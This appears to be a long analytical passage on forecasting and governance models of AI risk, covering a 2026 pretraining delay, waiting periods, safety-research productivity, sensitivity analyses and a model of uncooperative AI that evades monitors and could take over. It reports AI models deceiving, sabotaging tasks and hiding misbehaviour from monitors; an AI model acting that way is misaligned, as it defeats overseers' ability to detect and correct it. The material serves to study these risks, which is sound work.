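The full model uses an average incident rate, whereas real grievance tends to follow a few shocking incidents at unpredictable times. Its builders know the objection that such models give vague ideas false precision, and use the simulation mainly to check whether their causal account is consistent. They have not yet tested how much the results depend on the model's settings, so it is more useful for showing where regulation could stall than for predicting whether it will.

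### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic gave forecasters a real case to simulate when it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

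The AI Futures Project used its own model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay of one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep using its existing models to look for better algorithms, and the postponed run can presumably use whatever they find.

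The forecasters expect more from a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a new model for AI research. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. According to Lifland, a 14-day period throughout the takeoff would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

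Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, with a delay of 37 days for the short wait and 126 for a 60-day one. They used the same AI Futures Model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't confirm the model. In Gan's takeoff equations, by contrast, a lab that did all its research with the original Automated Coder would still reach TED-AI after about 30 months, because its compute keeps growing. A waiting period of any length could therefore delay TED-AI by at most about 12 months.

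The two to three days measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Model has no alignment level, so it can't estimate what Anthropic gains from better security and alignment. In Gan's main scenario, three more days of ordinary safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 74.7 percent. Six weeks of work on the next model's alignment could lower the risk much more, or very little, depending on what the researchers learn.

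Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

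## Where the numbers for alignment and research speed come from

How long a slowdown needs to last depends on how dangerous AI development is and how much of that danger a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured either, so Gan uses forecasters' judgments for both. EleutherAI had more data, because developers publish some figures on how often their AI systems misbehave, but its model also contains several guesses. The table shows where the main values come from.

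| Model | Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Data on AI training since the early 2010s |
| | Length of takeoff, risk at full speed | 18 months, 75% | Judgment |
| | Safety productivity | 0.086 a month | Calculated from judgments |
| | Elasticity of research speed to compute | 0.5 | Chosen as an illustration |
| Cooperative share | Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Data from monitors and simulated tests |
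| | Half-life of known misbehaviour | 4 months | Data from Anthropic's audits |
| | Share of misbehaviour that developers detect | 50% | Judgment, with loosely related data |
| | Leakage | 6.2% | Calculated from the three rows above and other assumptions |
| | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Judgment |

### Risks given as an example

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent all come from one paragraph in a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under the proposal, outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each AI company creates, and the government would cap it. The paragraph gives a hypothetical example in which the assessors conclude that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. In the example, the cap would lower that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

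The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also did not specify when a takeover counts as complete. The threshold could be, for example, the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centres, or the death of more than a billion people. The probability of takeover depends on which threshold the assessors choose.

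Eighteen months is at the slow end of the AI Futures Model's central forecasts. According to Gan, the published medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months. The forecasts are very uncertain, with 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

### From two percentages to a safety productivity

Gan infers how much a month of safety research achieves from two risk estimates, since the forecasters did not estimate it directly. This inference is valid only if regulation reduces risk by giving researchers more time, which Gan assumes by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. To match the two estimates, a year of ordinary safety research must shrink the later hazard to 35.6 percent of its former size, which requires a productivity of ln(1 / 0.356) / 12 = 0.086 a month.

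Changing the second percentage by ten points in either direction changes the resulting productivity by about a third. If the imagined assessors had expected a risk of 50 percent under regulation, the same method would give a productivity of 0.060. If they had expected 30 percent, it would give 0.117.

Treating the regulation as a pause is also questionable, because the AI Futures Project expected a cap on risk to help in ways other than giving early research more time, such as by leading companies to withdraw AI systems they caught misbehaving. Gan attributes the whole reduction to a year of early research, which probably overstates what that research would achieve.

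When Gan simulates a risk cap directly, as a ceiling on the monthly hazard, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 64.5 percent, so the model doesn't reproduce the original judgment. Gan calls the pause a modelling assumption and says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. They follow from the forecasters' example, and a regulator would need better evidence before using them to set a rule.

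### Lower estimates of the danger

Other people put the risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates were between 5 and 10 percent.

These estimates can't be compared directly with the 75 percent, which applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. A forecast for 2100 also covers futures in which AI develops slowly or governments intervene. Someone who saw a one-in-three chance of a full-speed takeoff, and no danger without one, could accept both the 75 percent and Samotsvety's 25 percent.

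Gan also runs the scenario with the lower risks, assuming that regulation removes the same fraction of the hazard each time. The last column shows the resulting risk under regulation.

| Risk at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Implied risk under regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2% |

Safety productivity is 0.086 in every row because each row assumes that regulation removes the same fraction of the risk. Gan cites no separate estimates of what regulation would achieve in the less dangerous cases. A forecaster who thought it would lower a 10 percent risk only to 5 percent would get a productivity of about 0.062. We can therefore use the lower forecasts to estimate the size of the danger, but not how fast research reduces it.

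### The misbehaviour that developers see

EleutherAI used AI systems to gather most of its evidence, while people made the final judgments. Its estimate of observed misbehaviour rests on two main sources:

- OpenAI uses automated monitors to check the written reasoning of its AI models in real use. The rate of deception they reported fell from about 4.8 percent for o3 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2.
- Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models on simulated coding and research work with an auditing framework called Gram. The models sabotaged about 2 to 3 percent of the tasks. In more natural scenarios, the rate fell to a fraction of a percent.

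EleutherAI bases its range of 1 to 5 percent, and its central value of 2.5 percent, on these two sources. The model describes AI systems building other AI systems inside a company, which neither source covers. Gram gives AI systems reasons to misbehave, so its rates may be too high. But AI systems cheat more on difficult problems, which are probably more common in AI research than in ordinary use, so the real rate could also be higher. EleutherAI did not adjust for either effect.

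Developers also miss some misbehaviour, and nobody has measured how much. In experiments where AI agents tried to hide side tasks, monitors caught between 30 and 90 percent of these attempts, depending partly on whether the monitors had access to the agents' reasoning. As a rough comparison, EleutherAI notes that organisations themselves discover about 43 percent of intrusions into their computer systems.

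It uses a detection rate of 50 percent, so the true rate of misbehaviour is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 percent. The true rate would be 8.3 percent with a detection rate of 30 percent, and 2.8 percent with a detection rate of 90 percent.

#### Working out leakage

Leakage, the accidental production of uncooperative AI, has not been measured directly. EleutherAI assumes that the uncooperative share is currently stable at 5 percent and calculates that, given how much misbehaviour developers fix, leakage of 6.2 percent would keep it there.

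The same calculation gives about 8.8 percent if developers detect 30 percent of misbehaviour, and 5.2 percent if they detect 90 percent. The starting share, the fraction fixed and the leakage rate all depend on the same uncertain judgment about detection, so varying them separately would miss the correlation between their errors.

The assumption that the share is stable is also uncertain. The deception rate OpenAI observed fell by two thirds, but part of that decline could be because its monitors no longer catch some misbehaviour.

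#### How fast developers fix known problems

The four-month half-life comes from five Anthropic model cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. Each card compares several generations of models on the same audit. The audits use a toolkit called Petri, in which another AI model scores the audited model's behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most misaligned.

A perfect model would score 1, so EleutherAI measures the distance from 1, and a fall from 3 to 2 counts as a halving. But the scores are not rates of misbehavior, so a model with half the distance does not necessarily misbehave half as often.

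The model's fix rate also depends on how quickly AI labour doubles, which EleutherAI also estimated. Revenue growth at AI companies suggests a doubling time of 7.2 months, while growth in effective compute suggests 3 to 3.6 months. The central value of five months lies between them and gives a fix rate of about 1.27.

The reported range for the fix rate, 1.1 to 2.0, covers only the differences between model cards. If AI labour doubled every three months and the half-life stayed at four months, the fix rate would be 0.75, well below that range. The data therefore support the half-life better than the fix rate.

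### Why the same model gets a worse score later

The half-life uses comparisons within one card because Anthropic's audits change between cards. The company moved from Petri 2.0 to Petri 3.0 and changed the judge each time. EleutherAI found that the same AI model's score tended to get worse from card to card.

Newer audits can find misbehaviour that older ones missed. In EleutherAI's equations, the detected share is

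m / (m + e)

where m stands for the methods that find misbehaviour and e for the ways it can escape them. An old model's e stays fixed while auditors improve m. If both start at 1, the audit detects half of the misbehaviour. Doubling m raises the detected share to two thirds. For a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks, the observed rate then rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

EleutherAI counts the worsening scores as support for its model. The support is limited because anyone who expects audits to improve would predict the same pattern. A harsher judge could also raise the scores without finding more misbehaviour.

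An alignment score therefore depends on the audit as well as the AI system. If a new model scores the same on a new audit as its predecessor did on an old one, the new model may well be better aligned, since its predecessor would probably do worse on the new audit. A chart joining the two scores would obscure this improvement. Even on a fixed audit, a drop in measured misbehaviour could mean either that developers removed the misbehaviour or that newer models hide it better.

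Repeated audits of old models could give modellers a measured detection rate to replace the assumed one. Suppose five successive audits of one model found misbehaviour in 2.5, 3.5, 4.3, 4.8 and 4.9 percent of its tasks. The results level off near 5 percent, which suggests that the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour.

EleutherAI recommends that developers keep old models, audits and examples of the models' work so that later researchers can make such comparisons. But the estimates would arrive late, and the results could also level off because auditors had run out of new ideas.

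### Measuring the speed of capability research

For capability research, modellers have evidence from inside a leading company in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave the team free use of its AI but did not pay for the assessment.

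The table compares recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
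| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower result in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Much of the evaluators' evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

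Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind the published conclusion about AI's contribution.

#### Updating the starting point

These results could improve EleutherAI's estimate that AI makes developers 20 percent faster. EleutherAI started with the 50 percent increase in productivity that Anthropic employees reported for themselves. It lowered that figure because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but it had to guess by how much.

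METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and previous research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Direct measurements of progress don't depend on survey answers, but they don't show how much of the progress AI caused.

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the assessment would also lower the calculated leakage from 6.2 to 5.0 percent, with the other inputs unchanged. AI that is already uncooperative would then account for more of the new misbehaviour, so less of it has to come from accidents. But the speed-up is for one company and may be different in the rest of the industry.

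#### A threshold inside the range of uncertainty

The measurement also matters for policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

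METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The main index is compatible with a speed-up of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so it can't show on its own whether the pace of progress has doubled.

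### Measuring the speed of safety research

A faster rise in capability scores is weak evidence about Gan's safety productivity, which measures how much research reduces danger. Chan and colleagues warn that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. For example, if an AI system hides its misbehaviour, researchers may think a safety method has worked when it has failed.

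Capability research often gives clearer results than alignment research. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. The benchmark results showed which predictions were right. Tests on today's AI cannot show as directly whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable system.

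Chan and colleagues want companies to track progress in automating the two kinds of research separately. They suggest three ways to do it:

- testing AI systems on both safety and capability research tasks
- surveying staff in both areas about how much AI helps them
- running randomised trials that compare the work of people and AI

The tests and surveys are easier to run, but the surveys would have the weaknesses that METR identified. Randomised trials take much more effort.

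Such data could show whether safety research gets faster as AI improves. If AI doubled the number of useful safety experiments per month, the constant productivity assumed in Gan's main scenario would look too pessimistic. Modellers would still have to estimate how much each experiment lowers the chance of catastrophe, since doubling the number of experiments may not double the protection they provide.

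### The objection of false precision

Gan reports safety productivity as 0.086116 a month. This number has five significant digits, but it comes from percentages that forecasters offered as an example. Critics of system dynamics, the method behind World3, have long objected that putting precise numbers on poorly understood concepts makes them look settled.

By their own account, the people who built the 2026 system dynamics model of AI governance had the opposite experience. Assumptions they had never examined became visible and uncomfortable once they had to be exact enough to calculate with, and more open questions emerged as the model developed. When they could not specify a link, or the simulation produced an implausible result, they went back to the research to find what they had misunderstood. In their view, a specific number does not have to express confidence.

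Gan's conversion is a good example of this benefit. The claim that regulation would reduce the risk to 40 percent leaves out details that an equation needs. A modeller has to decide how much of the reduction comes from research, when the research takes place and whether its results still apply to later systems. Readers can then disagree with each choice separately.

But the reply mainly describes what people learn by building a model. Someone who reads only that a policy lowers the risk from 75 to 2 percent doesn't learn those things. The governance model's builders also revise its logic when its results seem implausible to them. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it makes a plausible simulation weak evidence that their original beliefs were correct.

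EleutherAI lists a source and a weakness for most of its parameters. For instance, it admits that it has no strong reason to set the advantage of evasion over monitoring at 2 instead of 10. This does more to prevent misunderstanding than rounding 0.086116 to 0.09, which would make the number look less certain without making its source any clearer.

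## What sensitivity analyses show

A *sensitivity analysis* varies a model's assumptions to see which of them change its results. One such assumption in EleutherAI's model is the advantage of evasion. Under the model's equations, the uncooperative share of AI labour settles at about 25 percent when this advantage is set at 2, but climbs to 100 percent when it is set at 10.

### Four ways to vary a model

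The simplified coding forecast from the AI Futures Project makes a good example because it has only two main parameters, the doubling time of five months and the required uplift of 20. From a starting uplift of 2, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(20 − 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months.

The simplest method is to change *one parameter at a time*.

| Change | Wait for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
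| Required uplift halved to 10 | 16 months |
| Required uplift doubled to 40 | 26 months |
| Doubling time halved to 2.5 months | 11 months |
| Doubling time doubled to 10 months | 42 months |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the required uplift. Better data on the trend would therefore improve this forecast more than debating the threshold further.

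Monte Carlo analysis varies all the parameters together by drawing many random sets of values. If doubling times of 4, 5 and 6 months are equally likely, and so are thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, the probability of a wait of less than two years is two thirds, because six of the nine combinations give one. Adding 10 months as a fourth possible doubling time lowers the probability to one half. The probability therefore depends on the ranges the modeller chose.

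A *variance-based* analysis divides the variance of the results into shares, called Sobol indices, for each parameter and for their interactions. Suppose a lab either pauses for 12 months or doesn't, and safety research either works or does nothing, with even odds for each. The pause produces extra safety knowledge only if the research works. The pause alone then explains a third of the variance in that knowledge, whether the research works explains another third, and their interaction explains the rest. Someone who assumed the research does nothing and varied only the pause would conclude that pausing has no effect on safety knowledge.

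These three methods keep the equations fixed, whereas a *structural* analysis changes them. In the coding forecast, the uplift rises from 2 to 3 in the first five months. If it then kept rising by 1 every five months instead of accelerating, the wait would be 90 months. The two versions match for the first five months, but their forecasts differ by almost six years.

Modellers often save effort by asking experts which parameters matter and varying only those. Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014) tested this shortcut on the climate model DICE in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models using global sensitivity analysis*. They calculated Sobol indices for a much wider set of parameters and found the experts' choice was partly wrong. The ranking of parameters by importance also changed with the year, the climate policy and the type of cost they measured.

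DICE was more than twenty years old by then, and economists had studied it closely. The AI models are new, so their builders' intuitions about which parameters matter deserve even less trust.

### Growth and automation

In GATE, the speed of automation depends mainly on how much training compute full automation requires and how far below that level AI starts to automate more than the first 10 percent of tasks. With the default requirement of 10^36.5 calculations, an AI system trained with 10^33.5 can do 54 percent of tasks. If the requirement is 10^33, the low end of Epoch AI's plausible range, the same system can do all of them. If it is 10^41, the high end, and the distance between the two thresholds stays the same, the system can do only 10 percent.

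The economic effect of automation depends on how easily one task can replace another. The table shows how much effective labour could increase if AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and displaced workers moved to the other half.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.6 (GATE's default) | 5.8 times |
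| 0.8 | 32 times |

The two uncertainties compound each other. The elasticity hardly matters if AI can do few tasks, but if AI can do half of them, the elasticity determines whether the economy grows modestly or is transformed.

GATE offers preset scenarios that move many parameters to their 5th or 95th percentiles together. These presets help users see the model's range, but they are more extreme than they sound. If five parameters are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their 95th percentiles is about three in ten million, not one in twenty.

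Potlogea and Ho changed GATE's structure by adding three obstacles, and growth still became explosive around full automation. They kept the assumption that enough compute eventually automates every task, so their test cannot show what happens if some tasks can never be automated. Epoch AI cautions that varying parameters over plausible ranges would not fix the model's structural simplifications. For example, the model treats all algorithmic progress as reducing the compute that tasks require, although some algorithms make new tasks possible.

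The AI Futures Model is also sensitive to structural assumptions. As METR objected, one assumption about the trend in time horizons could move the first version's forecast by two decades. Monte Carlo runs can cover only the uncertainties that the modellers thought of, and the model's runs proved too narrow, since very few of them produced the speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's November report.

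#### Is research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent research gain per point on Epoch AI's capability index, well above the 9 percent they estimated. The threshold follows from

threshold = 1 / (6.5 × r)

where 6.5 is the number of index points that a 2.72-fold improvement in algorithms adds, and r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so r is 1.

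Other estimates of algorithmic progress give different thresholds. The table keeps research effort tripling each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The last row reverses their conclusion, because 7 percent is less than the estimated gain of 9 percent. The conclusion flips when algorithms improve more than about 6.5-fold a year. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, while the tenfold one covers the whole process of building a model.

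Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect. If effort grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved tenfold, the threshold would be 11 percent, and the acceleration would again fall short. One sign of such growth is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on two growth rates that outsiders can estimate only roughly.

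### Warming from AI

In the extension of DICE that includes AI, the size of AI's economic effect matters more for the climate than the emissions of data centres. Under weak climate policy, warming by 2100 differs by about 0.7 °C depending on whether AI is assumed to resemble earlier information technology or the Industrial Revolution. Ye and colleagues consider this assumption a deeper source of uncertainty about warming than any parameter for AI's own emissions.

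They also ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations, varying how much AI helps people adapt to climate change, how quickly AI capital becomes cleaner, and how much AI applications cut emissions elsewhere. They did not vary the size of the economic effect, which is the assumption that matters most, so the range of temperature forecasts in either of the two cases alone greatly understates the uncertainty.

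A separate test varied those three parameters along with the discount rate and the damage that warming does to output. Climate damage had the strongest effect on every result measured. Under weak policy, greater damage even led to slightly less warming, because a poorer world builds less capital and emits less carbon. The best carbon price depended mainly on climate damage and the discount rate, and only a little on how clean AI is.

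Which emission parameter matters more for temperature depends on the economic case. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the savings from AI applications matter more than the carbon intensity of AI capital. If it resembles the Industrial Revolution, carbon intensity matters more, because the world builds much more AI capital.

Ye and colleagues calculated that, for AI to reduce emissions overall, its applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by around 28 percent in the milder case and 90 percent in the stronger one. The 90 percent cut is like moving from Pakistan's carbon intensity today to Sweden's by 2050. The conclusion that AI adds to emissions is therefore hard to overturn in this model, particularly if AI greatly speeds up growth.

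In the milder case under weak policy, AI lowers the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2025 from 84 to 61 dollars, almost entirely because of the assumption that AI helps people to adapt. Without that assumption, AI lowers the harm only to 83 dollars.

### Gan's limits on danger and delay

Gan's two limits on safety productivity, 0.57 for any policy and 0.69 for learn-then-replay, are based on a hypothetical example, so it matters whether they hold under other assumptions.

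#### A slower takeoff

With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the two limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59. The lab has 48 months to learn instead of 30, but it also needs more knowledge. After the model is refitted to the same overall risk, the final system would be over three times as dangerous without safety research, and the ceiling is about a quarter lower. The extra time slightly outweighs these changes.

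A slower takeoff makes the limits easier to keep, but customers lose much more, which makes the policy harder to win support for. Under the strictest version of learn-then-replay, they lose 43 percent of the value of five years of services instead of 13 percent, because they get nothing until month 48. That version's probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity falls from 2 to 0.5 percent.

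#### Lower estimates of the danger

Gan also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75. The two limits on productivity did not change, mostly for arithmetic reasons, so the reruns are weaker support for the result than they seem.

The knowledge a lab needs depends on the ratio of the final system's danger to the ceiling. When the full-speed risk falls from 75 to 25 percent, the hazard shrinks to about 21 percent of its former size. Gan sets the ceiling so that keeping to it uses all 12 months of permitted delay, which means the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion. The ratio therefore stays at 57, and the lab needs the same 4.05 units of knowledge in the same time.

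The last column of the table shows what happens if the regulator keeps the original ceiling of 0.0492 a month. Gan does not study this case, but the numbers follow from the same formula.

| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling, per month | Minimum productivity with that ceiling | Minimum productivity with the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
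| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

A regulator who believes the lower estimates could either demand much more safety for the same delay or accept much weaker evidence about safety research. The limits are robust only if the regulator demands more safety.

#### Research that improves and knowledge that fades

Dropping the main scenario's assumptions of constant productivity and lasting knowledge has a larger effect.

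| Assumption | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The two limits in the second row are far apart. The first assumes that the lab could learn at the highest productivity throughout, whereas learn-then-replay does its most intensive research at the start, when productivity is lowest. Another policy might work between the limits, but the analysis does not identify one. In the third row, learning first fails at the fitted productivity. Gan's case for early safety research therefore depends much more on whether the results of that research apply to stronger systems than on whether the risk is 75 or 5 percent.

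With the slower takeoff, fading knowledge also changes the best time to start a 12-month pause. If half the knowledge fades and productivity stays constant, the best time moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about one percentage point more than pausing at once.

#### Which rules keep working

The most useful of Gan's reruns compare the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and danger. In each set, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and Gan adjusts each rule so that it delays development by 12 months. The table shows reductions in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, for eight of the ten sets. Negative numbers are increases.

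| Version | Fixed compute shares | Pause with safety research | Ceiling on monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 |
| Research half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 |
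| Safety research speeds up with total compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 |

Fixed shares and early pauses help in every version, though by very different amounts. Depending on the version, the ceiling ranges from being the best rule in the table to making catastrophe more likely. When research is weak, the lab has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that it spends many extra months operating dangerous systems.

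These results narrow the disagreement between Gan and the AI Futures Project, which prefers limits based on measured risk. The ceiling does better than fixed compute shares when safety research gets much better as AI improves, as the AI Futures Project expects, or as labs add chips. A regulator who didn't know which view was right would lose less by fixing compute shares, because fixed shares do only slightly worse than the ceiling when it works and far better when it fails.

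One fixed split of compute, with 50 percent for safety, 8 percent for capability research and 42 percent for customers, lowered the risk in all ten versions. It delayed development by at most 11.5 months and reduced services to customers over five years by about 5 percent. But the monthly hazard under this split still peaked at 0.42, more than eight times the ceiling in the main scenario.

#### What stays fixed matters too

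If safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario, the same ceiling of 0.0492 can raise or lower risk, depending on what else is held constant. If the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, the ceiling raises risk to 82 percent. If the underlying danger of AI stays the same instead, weaker research raises the risk at full speed to 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent.

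Both calculations halve research productivity, but they hold different estimates fixed. The first suits someone who trusts the estimate of overall risk, in which case weaker research implies that AI is less dangerous to begin with, and the second suits someone who trusts the estimate of the underlying danger. The modeller therefore has to state which estimate stays fixed. In both cases, the ceiling delays development by more than two years, so the regulator breaks the promise of a 12-month limit.

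### What keeps AI cooperative

On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share of AI labour levels off at 25 percent. Any one of these changes would bring it below the 10 percent line:

- Leakage is about half the central estimate.
- Uncooperative AI reproduces about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative AI.
- Monitoring is about three times as productive.
- Developers fix known misbehaviour about six times as fast.

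EleutherAI regards the first two mainly as facts about the world that may turn out better than expected, while developers could bring about the other two by spending more. Developers can fix only the problems they find, so even fixing those instantly would leave about 8 percent of AI labour uncooperative.

Improving both monitoring and repair works better than improving either alone. By the model's equations, doubling the productivity of monitoring lowers the long-run share to about 13 percent, and doubling the fix rate lowers it to about 15 percent. Doubling both lowers it to about 8 percent, as low as instant repair would with today's monitoring. Changing one parameter at a time therefore overstates how much effort safety takes in this model.

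The starting share of uncooperative AI, like the human inputs, hardly affects the long-run result. A lower starting share can still delay the rise, which might give developers time to change something else.

The model is more sensitive to whether misbehaviour spreads at all. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread to later systems, instead of all of it, uncooperative AI would end up with about 1.5 percent of the labour.

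#### Leakage and reproduction together

Varying leakage and reproduction separately hides how strongly they interact. The table gives the long-run uncooperative share that follows from the model's equations.

| Reproduction of uncooperative AI, relative to cooperative AI | Central leakage (6.2%) | Half the leakage (3.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% worse | 14% | 6% |
| Equal | 25% | just under 10% |
| 15% better | 100% | 100% |

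Halving leakage makes a large difference in the first two rows and none in the last. If uncooperative AI reproduces even somewhat better than cooperative AI, it grows faster than developers can correct it, and preventing accidents only postpones the takeover. A 15 percent reproductive advantage for uncooperative AI raises the central result by 75 percentage points, while a 15 percent disadvantage lowers it by only 11.

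The model is unreliable at such high shares, so the 100 percent is best read as a loss of control rather than an exact forecast. But the direction is clear, so the reproduction rate is among the first things to measure. EleutherAI warns that no single experiment can measure it, because it depends on the best strategy that uncooperative AI finds in the real world.

#### One world in three

EleutherAI also drew random values for seven parameters: leakage from AI, leakage from people, the advantage of evasion, the reproduction of uncooperative AI, the current and long-run detection rates, and AI's skill at monitoring compared with people's. In 35 percent of these simulations, the uncooperative share stays below 10 percent in the long run.

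This figure reflects the ranges at least as much as the evidence:

- **Leakage.** About 37 percent of the drawn values lie below 3 percent, the level that rescues the central path. If the lowest possible value were 1.5 percent instead of 0.6, only about 21 percent would.
- **Reproduction.** The range runs from 15 percent worse to 35 percent better than cooperative AI. The average draw therefore gives uncooperative AI a 10 percent advantage, although the central estimate gives it none.
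- **Fix rate.** It stays at its central value in every draw, although a lower rate can lead to takeover.

The first and third choices could raise or lower the 35 percent, but the range for reproduction makes the result more pessimistic than a range centred on equality would. The simulations support the claim that success and failure are both plausible, but they are weak evidence that failure is twice as likely as success.

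The sampled worlds also fail faster than the central path. Among those that end above 20 percent, half have crossed that level by the time AI labour is ten times human labour. The central path crosses it only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour. A forecast that used only the central values would show the danger developing much more slowly than it does in most of the bad worlds.

When leakage and reproduction rates fluctuate moderately over time, the share of good outcomes falls from 35 percent to 25 or 29 percent, depending on how common extreme swings are. Large fluctuations lower it to between 20 and 27 percent. The share falls because an unlucky period can let uncooperative AI become too common to remove, while a lucky period adds little lasting safety.

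#### Can developers tell which world they are in?

The same simulations show how informative the observed rate of misbehaviour would be. If a developer checks when AI labour equals human labour and the rate is no higher than today's, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent. If the rate is higher, the chance falls to 29 percent. When the check is made at the point where AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding chances are 79 and 22 percent.

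On these figures, only about one world in five gives the reassuring signal at the first check. The signal is never conclusive, because for every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Warnings are more dependable. By the time AI labour equals human labour, about a third of the sampled worlds have moved more than one percentage point away from every good path. Observed misbehaviour is therefore a good reason to increase safety efforts when it rises, but a poor reason to relax them when it is low.

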